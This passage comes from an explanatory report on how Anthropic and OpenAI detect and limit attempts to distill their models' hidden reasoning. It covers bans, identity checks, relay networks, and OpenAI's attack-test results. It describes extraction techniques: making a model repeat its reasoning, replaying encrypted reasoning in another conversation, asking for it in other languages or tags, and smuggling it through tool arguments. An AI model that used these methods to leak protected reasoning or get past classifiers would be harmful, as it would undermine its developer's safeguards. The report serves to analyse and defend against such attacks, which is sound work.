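Anthropic calls part of its detection "behavioral fingerprinting" but doesn't describe the technique. The general idea is to identify users by their habits instead of their sign-up details. A distiller can replace an email address or a payment card in minutes, but rewriting the software that sends the requests takes longer, so new accounts are likely to behave like the banned ones. If Anthropic has the fingerprint of an earlier campaign, it may recognise the next one from its first few hundred requests.

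Proxy networks make these fingerprints harder to detect by mixing requests from different customers in the same account. If an account sends 30 requests a day and only five come from the distiller, the pattern appears in only a sixth of the account's traffic.

### The bans reported in October

Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic often did so within two hours of a campaign's start, while 许 says only that it dealt with some of the accounts within two hours of their starting an attack. "Often" suggests that quick bans are normal, but "some" could mean a small minority. The two-hour figure applies only to accounts that Anthropic caught, so an account it never recognised could have run for months without affecting the figure.

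The total is also small compared with the hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic estimates proxy networks control. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for all violations between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Even 99,000 distillation bans would be less than 1 percent of the 2026 figure, although the two counts may cover different periods. Some of the other bans may also have hindered distillers, for instance by closing accounts that a reseller had registered but not yet used.

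OpenAI bans accounts on a similar or larger scale. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

The defences Anthropic listed in February were detection, information sharing, stricter checks on some accounts and changes to make Claude's output less useful for distillation. None of these shuts out a whole proxy network at once, so "blocking proxy networks" describes them only loosely. In describing the October post, 许 mentions proxy networks in connection with preserved thinking, which closes off one way for distillers to use these networks for repeated attempts at protected reasoning. A network can therefore keep selling ordinary access to Claude through accounts Anthropic hasn't found.

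### What a short-lived account costs a distiller

A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter to ban accounts faster. Suppose a distiller has found a way to make Claude Opus 5.5 repeat its hidden reasoning in its answer. For each problem, the distiller sends 10,000 tokens of code and instructions. Claude writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then repeats them in its answer. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the exchange costs 20 cents and yields 4,000 usable tokens. Opening the account costs another $10 for things like an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

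At two requests an hour, the account completes 672 exchanges in two weeks. That is close to the average of about 670 per account in Anthropic's February disclosure, which reported 16 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts. The account yields almost 2.7 million tokens of reasoning for $144, or $54 per million.

If Anthropic bans the account after two hours, it completes four exchanges and yields 16,000 tokens. The distiller has paid 80 cents for the exchanges and $10 for the account, which comes to $675 per million tokens. The yield per account has fallen by a factor of 168, but the cost per token has risen by a factor of about 12.6. The reason is that only part of the cost depends on how long the account lasts:

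cost per usable token = c / t + A / (n × t)

Here c is the API charge for one exchange, t is the number of usable tokens it yields, A is the cost of opening an account, and n is the number of exchanges before the ban. An early ban lowers n, which raises only the second part.

A distiller who pays with a stolen card avoids the first part, and their cost rises the full 168-fold, from about $4 to $625 per million tokens. Quick bans therefore do the most damage to these distillers, whom Anthropic can't deter by charging for refused requests.

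The obvious response for an attacker is to work faster. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or 35 an hour. The table shows the effect of that pace in the example.

| Life and pace of the account | Exchanges | Usable tokens | Cost per million, charges paid | Cost per million, stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, 2 an hour | 672 | 2,688,000 | $54 | $4 |
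| Two hours, 2 an hour | 4 | 16,000 | $675 | $625 |
| Two hours, 35 an hour | 70 | 280,000 | $86 | $36 |

A distiller can recover most of what it loses to a ban by sending requests faster, so banning an account after two hours is a strong measure only if something also limits its request rate. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Classifiers also make distillation more expensive. If they refused nine out of ten requests before Claude wrote anything, an account that sent requests slowly and was banned after two hours would cost its owner about $6,400 per million usable tokens.

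A large network is also hard to maintain when its accounts are banned quickly. The biggest one Anthropic described in February had more than 20,000 accounts. If each lasted two weeks, the operator would need about 1,430 new accounts a day to replace them. If they lasted two hours, it would need 240,000 a day, which would be difficult to hide and would cost $2.4 million a day at $10 each.

The $10 account price is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If an account cost $1, reasoning from the slow two-hour account would cost about $113 per million tokens, only about twice as much as from a two-week account. Making accounts harder to get is therefore as important as closing them quickly.

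### Making accounts harder to obtain

Resellers have been able to get accounts cheaply. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, describes research into a Chinese grey market that sold access to Claude at 90 percent off. Most participants handle only one or two steps of the trade. In the first step, operators register accounts in bulk to collect free API credits, exploit corporate discounts, or split $200 Max subscriptions among several users.

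This research came out months before the October post, so it doesn't show how the market has reacted. Prices would be a useful test, because if bans have made accounts scarce, resellers should no longer be able to offer discounts close to 90 percent.

Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes would be attractive if they bring free credits or a higher level of trust. A false laboratory might invent a university department, and requiring proof that the department exists would stop or at least slow it. Security research needs particular care because Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

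By April, Anthropic was also asking some individuals to verify their identity. Business Today (2026) describes a "quick identity check" in which users submitted an identity document and gave access to their camera. An outside company, Persona, runs the check. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on the documents, and that Persona may use them only for verification and preventing fraud. Some users still objected on social media. Identity checks make each fraudulent account harder to create, since an operator needs a convincing document or a person willing to lend one. But honest customers also have to hand over sensitive information because other people have misused accounts.

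Stolen API keys get around these checks, because the account's real owner has already passed them. On November 5, Anthropic began testing a feature that lets a company list the internet addresses its requests should come from. The covered services then refuse requests from any other address, so a thief can't simply use the key from a proxy network. The feature only protects companies that switch it on, and it doesn't help those whose staff connect from unpredictable places.

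### Campaigns that span several companies

A distiller can also hide a campaign by splitting it across providers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that Chinese AI companies do this deliberately, and that their systems automatically switch to another route when a provider tries to block them. If the 400 accounts in the earlier example were split evenly across four providers, each provider would see only 100.

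Cloud platforms also split the evidence that accounts are linked between two companies. Since October 22, customers have been able to use Google Cloud to buy access to a version of Claude that Anthropic operates. Google controls access and handles billing, so it is presumably better placed to notice that 100 accounts share six payment cards, while Anthropic can more easily see that they all send the same request.

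Anthropic said in February that it was sharing indicators, which are technical clues that another company can look for in its own records, with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator might be an internet address that a proxy network uses, or a pattern in how its accounts sign up. A cloud provider that receives one can search for matching accounts without seeing the rest of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic said again in September that it had shared intelligence about the operations it disrupted "where appropriate", which leaves open how much each partner receives.

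Outside researchers also identify relays, the servers through which resellers pass customers' requests. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that Team Cymru, a company that tracks internet threats, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. The count later passed 80,000. Team Cymru gave the addresses to the AI providers concerned.

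A list of relay addresses has limited value because the relays are so spread out. The first 10,867 ran on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. Most used sub2api or an older program, Claude Relay Service, both of which anyone can download from the code-sharing site GitHub. The current version manages users, bills each one separately and converts subscriptions into API access, so a reseller who loses a relay can soon set up another. Of the 26 businesses that sponsor sub2api, seven sell residential proxies, the kind of disguise Alibaba's operators used.

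The study is better evidence of resale than of distillation. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that so much uploading could fit large-scale automated querying, though the researchers couldn't read the messages. Ordinary coding work would also produce a lopsided ratio, because the software resends the whole conversation with every request. A distiller seeking long pieces of reasoning might even have a lower ratio than a programmer.

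Other Chinese companies reportedly reached Claude without a reseller. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the firms that allegedly used overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. These reports are about access rather than distillation, and a company that breaks Anthropic's regional rules may only want a good coding assistant for its engineers. But a distiller could use the same methods, and a subsidiary with a real office and bank account would be much harder to spot than a batch of fake customers.

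许 reports that Anthropic urged other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build defences too, because attackers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Sharing indicators helps only if the company receiving them is willing to lose the customers they identify.

### Banning one customer of a reseller

Some businesses resell Claude with Anthropic's knowledge or build products on it for thousands of users. If one user is distilling Claude, that user's requests come through the same account as everyone else's. Anthropic previously had to either act against the whole business or let the distillation continue while it resolved the matter with the owner.

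On October 20, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which platforms use to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban only that customer. Since October 21, platforms have been able to look up which of their customers are restricted or banned. Anthropic is also testing automatically notifying platforms when a restriction or ban begins or ends.

Anthropic's developer page *List User Profiles* describes two types of profile. An "application" profile represents an individual user of a product built on Claude, such as a teacher who uses a lesson-planning program. A "passthrough" profile represents a company to which the platform resells Claude. Profiles have fields for the customer's name, country, and the date they joined the platform. They can also record approvals that Anthropic has given the customer, such as for cybersecurity work.

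Profiles should make bans fairer and detection easier. Suppose a reseller has 500 customers and one of them sends 2,000 nearly identical requests a day. Those requests might go unnoticed among 100,000 others in the reseller's combined traffic, but they are obvious when the traffic is sorted by customer.

Anthropic doesn't verify the details that platforms supply in user profiles, so a dishonest reseller could divide one distiller among 50 invented customers, then create another 50 after a ban. Platforms can send customers to Anthropic's Verification Portal, which could expose invented names if Anthropic required it. Anthropic can also look for patterns across profiles, as it does across accounts, and ban the whole reseller if the customers are fake. The profiles mainly benefit honest platforms, since a proxy network that sells anonymity has little reason to identify its buyers. User profiles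 were introduced after the October post, so they didn't contribute to the reduction that Anthropic reported.

### Bans that hit the wrong people

A mistaken ban does far more harm than a mistaken refusal, because banning one organisation can stop dozens of people from working. Tom's Hardware reported that in April Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts. The company complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the service. The ban was apparently a false positive, probably from an automated system. The report doesn't connect the case to distillation, and the ban happened months before the October measures.

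Individual subscribers have complained too. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that one user claimed to have lost access just after renewing for 12 months, despite only having built a program to track usage. An Anthropic employee replied to the wider complaints that customers may hold several Max subscriptions and that enforcement targets people who resell tokens. That distinction is reasonable but difficult to apply from usage patterns alone, because a programmer who switches between three subscriptions to avoid usage limits and a reseller who splits three among 15 buyers can both produce heavy traffic at all hours.

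The false-positive rate below 0.1 percent applies to the classifiers that screen requests, so it doesn't measure how often Anthropic bans the wrong customer. If Anthropic had banned 30,000 accounts and 1 percent of the bans were mistakes, 300 customers would have lost access. Acting within two hours also leaves little time for a person to check the evidence. Anthropic could reduce the harm by putting a low usage limit on doubtful accounts while someone reviews them, and immediately banning only accounts that closely match a known campaign. A distiller would gain some extra hours of access but could extract little reasoning under that limit.

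## How the 90 to 99 percent reduction was measured

Anthropic estimates that distillers obtain 90 to 99 percent less of Claude's reasoning with bans and its other safeguards in place. It based this estimate on its own count of activity on its platform. Radar Digital stresses that this is not an independent measurement and does not show that the attacks have stopped.

### Reasoning tokens and other data

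Anthropic's two statements of the result give matching ratios for different quantities. Its October post refers to "data harvested", while the version in Deccan Chronicle refers to reasoning tokens. "Data" is much broader, since distillers also collect answers and summaries.

Suppose a distiller collected 1 billion tokens of Claude's reasoning in July, along with 600 million tokens of answers and summaries. In October it collects only 50 million tokens of reasoning but the same amount of answers and summaries. The amount of reasoning has fallen by 95 percent, while the total has fallen by 59 percent, from 1.6 billion tokens to 650 million.

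The 90 to 99 percent reduction almost certainly applies to extracted reasoning, not to all distillation. 许 writes that extracted reasoning fell to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and Radar Digital reports that Anthropic calculated the reduction from estimates of extracted reasoning tokens. The one-line description of the October post refers to a fall of more than 90 percent in "the rate of distillation", which is therefore broader than what Anthropic measured. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers, or has Claude grade its own model's work, is still distilling Claude even if it never sees the hidden reasoning.

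Some requests are also hard to classify. DeepSeek had Claude look at a completed answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Claude writes this text from scratch instead of copying a thinking block, but it can serve the same purpose in training. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital says whether Anthropic counts it as extracted reasoning. If Anthropic doesn't, a distiller could switch to this method and appear to have stopped extracting reasoning.

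### A tenfold range

Out of a billion reasoning tokens, distillers would still get 100 million after a 90 percent reduction, but only 10 million after a 99 percent reduction. A laboratory that once needed two weeks to collect its training data would need 20 weeks at 90 percent, which is a nuisance, and almost four years at 99 percent, by which time the data would be worthless.

What remains after a 90 to 99 percent reduction can still be large. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* roughly estimates that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with a training set of 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3, an open model. A tenth of the February total would be 15 to 40 billion tokens, roughly one to two times the size of that training set. A hundredth would be at most 4 billion. The comparison is loose because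 the February estimate isn't limited to reasoning.

The reduction also applies only to new material. A distiller who extracted a billion tokens a month from February through August still has all 7 billion and can train on them again.

Anthropic could mean several things by the range. It might be unsure of a single total, or it might have found a 99 percent reduction on some models and a 90 percent reduction on others. In the second case, the total reduction would depend on which models distillers had used most. If they had taken 900 million of their billion tokens from the models with the 90 percent reduction, they would still obtain 91 million tokens, and the total reduction would be just under 91 percent.

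### What Anthropic compared

Press accounts of the October post make clear that Anthropic estimated reasoning tokens on its own platform, and that it regards the evidence as early. They leave out most of what an outsider would need to check the calculation. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital states:

- the dates of the two periods that Anthropic compared;
- how many tokens distillers extracted in either period;
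- which models the estimate covers, and whether it includes Claude on other companies' cloud platforms;
- how Anthropic decides that a piece of text is extracted reasoning and that the person who received it is a distiller.

The choice of the earlier period could change the result considerably, because distillation comes in bursts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day but averaged about 1.6 million a day from May to July, for a total of 151 million. If Alibaba's traffic had later dropped to 300,000 exchanges a day, the reduction would be about 90 percent from the peak but about 82 percent from the average.

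Anthropic's earlier disclosures can't supply the missing baseline because they don't include token counts. In February Anthropic counted exchanges, which vary greatly in length. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the extraction alleged in June as a number of responses.

Still, the exchange counts suggest how much the starting point matters. The September figures for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges. A 90 percent cut would leave 19 million, more than the 16 million that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.9 million. These counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but a 90 percent cut from the summer's high level may only return distillation to its winter level.

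### Extraction that Anthropic doesn't notice

The most serious problem with this measurement is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers have become better at hiding, the count will fall even if the actual amount of extraction does not.

The size of this error depends on how the share of extraction that Anthropic detects has changed. Suppose distillers extracted 1,000 million tokens in July and Anthropic detected 90 percent of that, so it counted 900 million. In October it counts 45 million, an apparent fall of 95 percent. But if it now detects only half of all extraction, the true October figure is 90 million, and the true fall is 91 percent. In general:

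true remaining share = observed remaining share × (share detected before ÷ share detected after)

In the example, that is 5 percent × (90 ÷ 50), or 9 percent. The table applies the formula to three observed falls, assuming that Anthropic detected 90 percent of extraction before the new safeguards.

| Share of extraction detected afterwards | True fall if the observed fall is 90% | True fall if it is 95% | True fall if it is 99% |
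|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 91% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 55% | 77.5% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 91% |

A large loss of detection would affect the lower end of Anthropic's range much more than the upper end. If Anthropic had gone from detecting 90 percent of extraction to detecting 10 percent, a measured fall of 90 percent would mean that extraction had really fallen by only 10 percent. A measured fall of 99 percent would still mean a real fall of 91 percent.

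That is an extreme case, and the error can also go the other way, because Anthropic has been building better detection tools all year. If it caught half of all extraction before and catches 90 percent now, an observed fall of 95 percent means extraction actually fell by about 97 percent.

Detection has probably become harder, though. In February, Anthropic described the hallmarks of distillation as huge volume in a few subjects and very repetitive requests. Distillers who lose accounts for behaving this way have a reason to slow down and vary their prompts, and those who do are the most likely to remain active.

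Anthropic may also use the same tools to block requests for hidden reasoning and to count how much reasoning leaks. It refuses the requests its classifier recognises, so distillers get reasoning only from those the classifier misses. A count based on that classifier would miss them too, and would be close to zero however much reasoning was leaking. Since Anthropic still finds 1 to 10 percent of the former amount, it presumably has some other way to detect leaks.

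Anthropic could compare Claude's answers with the reasoning in its thinking blocks, which Anthropic can decrypt. If 3,000 tokens of a 3,500-token answer closely match the hidden reasoning, Claude has probably repeated it. A distiller could defeat a simple comparison by asking for the reasoning in another language. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers have stopped such requests, as well as requests to put the reasoning inside specified tags, so distillers have been trying to disguise the reasoning they extract.

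Recent extraction will tend to look smaller than it was, because investigations can take weeks. Anthropic published its figures for May to July on September 10. By October 12, it had spent more than two months in a position to find distillers who were active in July, but only days for any who had started in October. Anthropic could correct for this by recounting the same weeks a few months later.

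Counting legitimate customers as attackers could also inflate the measured reduction. If Anthropic's summer count included legitimate companies that asked Claude to explain its decisions, and the classifiers now refuse those requests, the count would fall even if distillers got as much from Claude as before. This effect is probably small given the low false-positive rate Anthropic reports, unless Anthropic treats every request for Claude's reasoning as an attack.

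### Fewer attempts or fewer successes

Even a perfectly accurate count wouldn't prove that the safeguards caused the fall. The amount that distillers extract depends on how often they try as well as on how often they succeed:

tokens extracted = attempts × share that succeed × tokens per success

Suppose distillers made a million attempts in July, 80 percent succeeded, and each success yielded 4,000 tokens, for a total of 3.2 billion. In October they made half a million attempts and only 10 percent succeeded, which yielded 200 million tokens, a fall of about 94 percent. With a million attempts again, they would have extracted 400 million tokens, a fall of 87.5 percent. In this example, the safeguards caused most of the reduction, but the drop in attempts brought it above 90 percent.

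Distillers might try less often for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. A laboratory that has collected enough data for its next model has little need to continue, and several campaigns in Anthropic's September report covered less than three weeks. Publicity may have discouraged others. In September, Anthropic and three US agencies named the companies they held responsible, and Anthropic revealed that Moonshot's secret forwarding had exposed its customers' files, which gave Moonshot good reason to stop.

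Two facts suggest that distillers didn't just lose interest on their own. First, Anthropic released four new models between September 1 and October 7, and new models attract distillers. During its earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Second, Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers. That total probably includes the text they sent as well as the text they wanted, and it may cover many months, so it can't be compared directly with the amount of extracted reasoning. But a total that large would be surprising if most distillers had stopped trying.

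Anthropic could largely settle how much of the reduction came from the safeguards by publishing the number of attempts as well as the number of tokens extracted. If attempts held steady while extraction fell sharply, the safeguards would account for nearly all of the reduction.

### Distillers who move elsewhere

Some of the lost extraction may have moved to other companies' models, an effect called displacement. Suppose a distiller used to take a billion tokens of reasoning from Claude, and now takes 50 million from Claude and 900 million from a competitor's model. Anthropic would correctly report a 95 percent fall, but the distiller's total supply would be down only 5 percent.

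Anthropic cannot directly count what distillers take from its competitors, but Zhipu's move away from Fable shows that displacement has happened at least once.

Distillers who switch from Claude to another model are worse off if that model is a worse teacher or more expensive. A distiller who uses the second-best model will probably build a somewhat weaker student. So a fall in extraction from Claude has some value even when every distiller finds a substitute, though far less than a reader might infer from the percentage.

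Distillers can also switch to older Claude models or to accounts exempt from the prefix check. How this affects the estimate depends on which models Anthropic counted. For example, distillers might have taken 800 million tokens from the newer models and 200 million from Opus 4.8 before the change, and 8 million and 500 million after it. Extraction from the newer models would then have fallen by 99 percent, but total extraction would have fallen by only about half.

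Radar Digital describes the estimate as covering Anthropic's platform, which suggests that Anthropic counted older models too. In that case, the total would reflect any extraction that shifted to those models, but only if Anthropic detects extraction equally well on models with fewer safeguards. Exempt accounts raise less doubt, because the API records edits to earlier messages even when it lets Claude read the thinking block.

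### Which safeguard deserves the credit

Anthropic introduced several measures within a few weeks, so no one can tell from the combined result how much each contributed. By October 12 the prefix check, account binding on two models, and charges for refused requests had all been in force for six weeks or less. Classifiers and bans were older, but Anthropic had been changing them too.

How much each measure appears to contribute also depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose the prefix check stops half of all extraction, the classifiers stop 80 percent of what is left, and quick bans then halve the remainder. Out of 1,000 tokens, 500 get past the prefix check, 100 get past the classifiers and 50 get past the bans, a total reduction of 95 percent. Counted last, the bans appear to stop only 50 tokens, but they would have stopped 500 if they had been the only safeguard.

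A better way to judge a measure is to estimate how much more would leak without it. In this example, removing the bans would double the leak from 50 tokens to 100, and removing the classifiers would increase it to 250. These figures are correct only if the measures work independently. In practice the measures may overlap, because a distiller whose requests the classifiers keep refusing is also easier to identify and ban.

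Anthropic's staggered schedule could help separate the effects. On Fable 5.1, accounts opened in the week before the August 31 cutoff for the prefix check should otherwise be fairly similar to those opened in the week after it. If the later group yielded far less reasoning per account, the prefix check would be the likely reason. But distillers may have shifted their work to the earlier accounts once they noticed the difference, so the comparison would be most reliable for the first few days.

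### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic has admitted it doesn't know how long the reduction will last, according to Radar Digital, and it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attack on the full set of defences. The estimate may partly reflect the time distillers needed to rewrite software they had built around the old rules.

Libon and colleagues note that researchers have often overestimated defences in machine learning by testing them against attackers who don't adapt. For example, tools meant to stop AI image generators from imitating artists' styles later failed against stronger attacks, as did defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Anthropic's evidence is better than a laboratory test in one respect, because it comes from real distillers with money and a strong motive. But it reflects only the methods those distillers used in the first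 weeks.

Some distillers, such as the laboratory that sent 12,000 test requests, have already shown that they can adapt. One reliable new technique could undo much of the reduction within days, so the October figure is weak evidence of the size of the reduction in December.

### What would confirm the estimate

Anthropic could make its estimate much more informative without revealing how it detects distillers. It could publish monthly totals of extracted reasoning tokens since early 2026, broken down by model and account age. A sharp fall on Fable 5.1 among new accounts, with no matching rise elsewhere, would be strong evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic could also apply its current detection methods to stored records from the summer, so that both periods are counted the same way.

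Anthropic would need outsiders' help to measure the share of extraction it misses. An independent team could secretly run its own distillation campaigns, using many accounts and several styles of attack, and record exactly what it extracted. If the team extracted 10 million tokens and Anthropic's routine count found 6 million of them, Anthropic would be detecting about 60 percent of that kind of extraction. That detection rate is the number missing from the second half of the formula. The estimate would be reliable only if the team copied real distillers' methods, including the slower and better-disguised ones.

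A separate test could measure how hard the safeguards are to beat. Testers might receive 500 accounts, $50,000 and a month to extract as much reasoning as possible, first from a version of Claude without the new safeguards and then from the protected one. Anthropic could check the extracted text against the original reasoning to exclude anything Claude had invented. OpenAI, by comparison, has published figures from tests of its own defences.

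Libon and colleagues recommend giving such testers a budget based on what a real attacker could afford, and repeating the test with attackers of different strengths. A real attacker might spend a lot, since the alternative is to train a comparable model without using Claude. They also recommend testing through the interface that customers use, and retesting whenever it changes.

On November 9, Anthropic ended the exemption for older accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its help page now lists them as models on which the prefix check covers every account, but gives no new estimate of how much reasoning distillers obtain. Anthropic edited the October post five days after publishing it and left the range at 90 to 99 percent, but both versions predate the November change. A new count would show whether ending the exemption has made any further difference.

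## How OpenAI defends its models against the same attacks

OpenAI also shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning and gives developers the full text in encrypted form. In July 2026, distillers ran a coordinated campaign to obtain that text. OpenAI disclosed the campaign on September 30. On November 20, it described its defences in more detail and published the results of its own tests.

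### The campaign of July 2026

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the distillers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out there in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the distillers did not break the encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. As with Claude, the weakness was that the model can read the encrypted reasoning and takes instructions from whoever has it.

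OpenAI traced the activity back to July 1. It grew gradually until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. Each user sent an average of only four requests over those two days, so volume alone would not have identified an account as suspicious. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. That rapid growth suggests the operators had finished testing and were expanding.

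These figures count attempts, not successes, as the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) points out, so they don't show how much reasoning the distillers obtained. They are much smaller than the millions of exchanges that Anthropic has reported, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's totals cover weeks or months and include everything from coding to grading, while OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one extraction technique.

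OpenAI believes that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, though it is unsure whether all of the activity was related. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic explained more in February, when it described matching request metadata to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. OpenAI's accusation is plausible because Anthropic separately reported a large Moonshot campaign against Claude in the same month, but that report doesn't show who controlled the accounts on OpenAI's platform.

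OpenAI banned the accounts, improved its controls on new sign-ups, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, after the campaign had ended, so the bans may have stopped these distillers before OpenAI fixed the bug they were using.

OpenAI also says other developers' models have the same vulnerability, and it shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic's prefix check stops this method on the accounts it covers.

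### Protecting each request

OpenAI's first defence is to train the model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning. This is a form of adversarial training that uses attacks that worked in the past as examples. The model must still answer ordinary requests for explanation. If a student asks a homework program why a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the model should explain, even though a good explanation may resemble its hidden reasoning.

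Training on old attacks gives less protection against new kinds, so OpenAI also uses classifiers to check user inputs for extraction attempts and the model's replies for leaked reasoning. If a well-disguised request gets past the input classifiers, the output classifiers might still catch the leak.

The output classifiers also check the arguments, or values, that a model passes to tools. A travel assistant's booking tool, for example, might need a date, a room type and a note for the hotel. The developer's software receives all three, so a distiller who designed the tool could try to have the model put its reasoning in the note. The visible answer might say only that the room is booked, and a classifier that checked only that answer would miss the leak. O’Shei reports that OpenAI scans these arguments before returning them to the developer. This check may also cause mistaken refusals, because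 a legitimate note explaining why the assistant chose a particular room could look similar.

GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17, also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops all the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI prevents older, less protected model families from reading newer models' reasoning, much as Anthropic does.

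These layers can work well together even if none is very good alone. If their failures were unrelated, three layers that each missed one attack in eight would together miss one in 512. But a disguise that gets past the model may well get past the classifiers too.

### Accounts and resellers

OpenAI also looks for links between accounts and acts against whole groups of them. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that this enforcement sped up significantly over the summer and that OpenAI had detected several campaigns in 2026. The faster pace could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

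OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on the same day as the November post. According to 日本時事新聞, they prohibit customers from using OpenAI's models or their output to develop a substitute for those models. The ban covers writing training data and exercises, grading or ranking answers, selecting data, and attempting to extract protected reasoning. It would therefore cover most of the ways Zhipu used Claude. It also applies to people who do the work for someone else or don't train a model themselves, such as an intermediary that collects transcripts for a laboratory.

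Businesses now need OpenAI's approval before they give third parties direct access to its models, though they don't need it just to build the models into a feature of their own app. Proxy networks that rely on false identities are unlikely to apply for approval, but OpenAI can now close an unapproved reseller's account without proving that the reseller's customers are distilling the models.

### What the attack tests found

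OpenAI tested its defences using six AI models as attackers. Each adjusted its approach based on the replies it received and had only the information an outside user would have. The table shows the average success rate of their attacks.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
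| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker would now need about 500 attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request, up from about two, and 111 to extract it from the current request, up from about four. The current request is therefore now the easier target, and a distiller who can use either will choose it. The success rate against whichever request is easier has fallen from 54 percent to 0.9 percent, a factor of 60. This is less than the factor of 270 in the top row but still a very large improvement.

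The average over six attackers can hide a weakness that one of them has found. If all six made the same number of attempts, a rate of 0.9 percent could mean that each succeeded 0.9 percent of the time, or that one succeeded 5.4 percent of the time and the other five never did. In the second case, a distiller who copied the successful attacker would need about 19 attempts per success instead of 111.

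The average also doesn't show whether a success can be repeated. Suppose a laboratory tried 12,000 different techniques, as one did against Claude, and 0.2 percent of them, or 24, worked. Flukes would be of little use to the laboratory, but even one technique that worked reliably would be enough to use in a campaign.

The number of attempts matters too, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't report it. Two successes in 1,000 attempts would give a rate of 0.2 percent, but allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.7 percent.

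A model's resistance to jailbreaks is evidently a poor guide to how well it protects its reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, five weeks after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign, more than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning still succeeded against its original safeguards. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6.2, by contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes an OpenAI summary that lists stronger protection against distillation but also "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led the company to adjust when the models refuse.

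OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards between the two tests, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improved defences to GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the test on that model would help separate the two effects.

OpenAI's November post also gives no false-positive rate, according to 日本時事新聞. That is a serious omission, because a company can stop more attacks by refusing more requests. An attack success rate of 0.2 percent would be much less impressive if the classifiers also blocked one legitimate request in 50.

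### What students learned from exact reasoning

OpenAI justifies these restrictions with an experiment similar to Anthropic's, except that it measured cybersecurity skills. A teacher model of the Astra class carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model on records of this work, one with the summaries that users can see and the other with the exact reasoning. Afterwards, both copies went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

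One of the two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as the programs that browsers use. The other, SEC-bench Pro, also measures cyber skills. The table gives the students' scores at the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning | Difference, in points |
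|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | after | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

Exact reasoning gave better results in every row. After reinforcement learning, the differences were close to the 8.6 points that Anthropic found on software problems, though the tests and student models were different.

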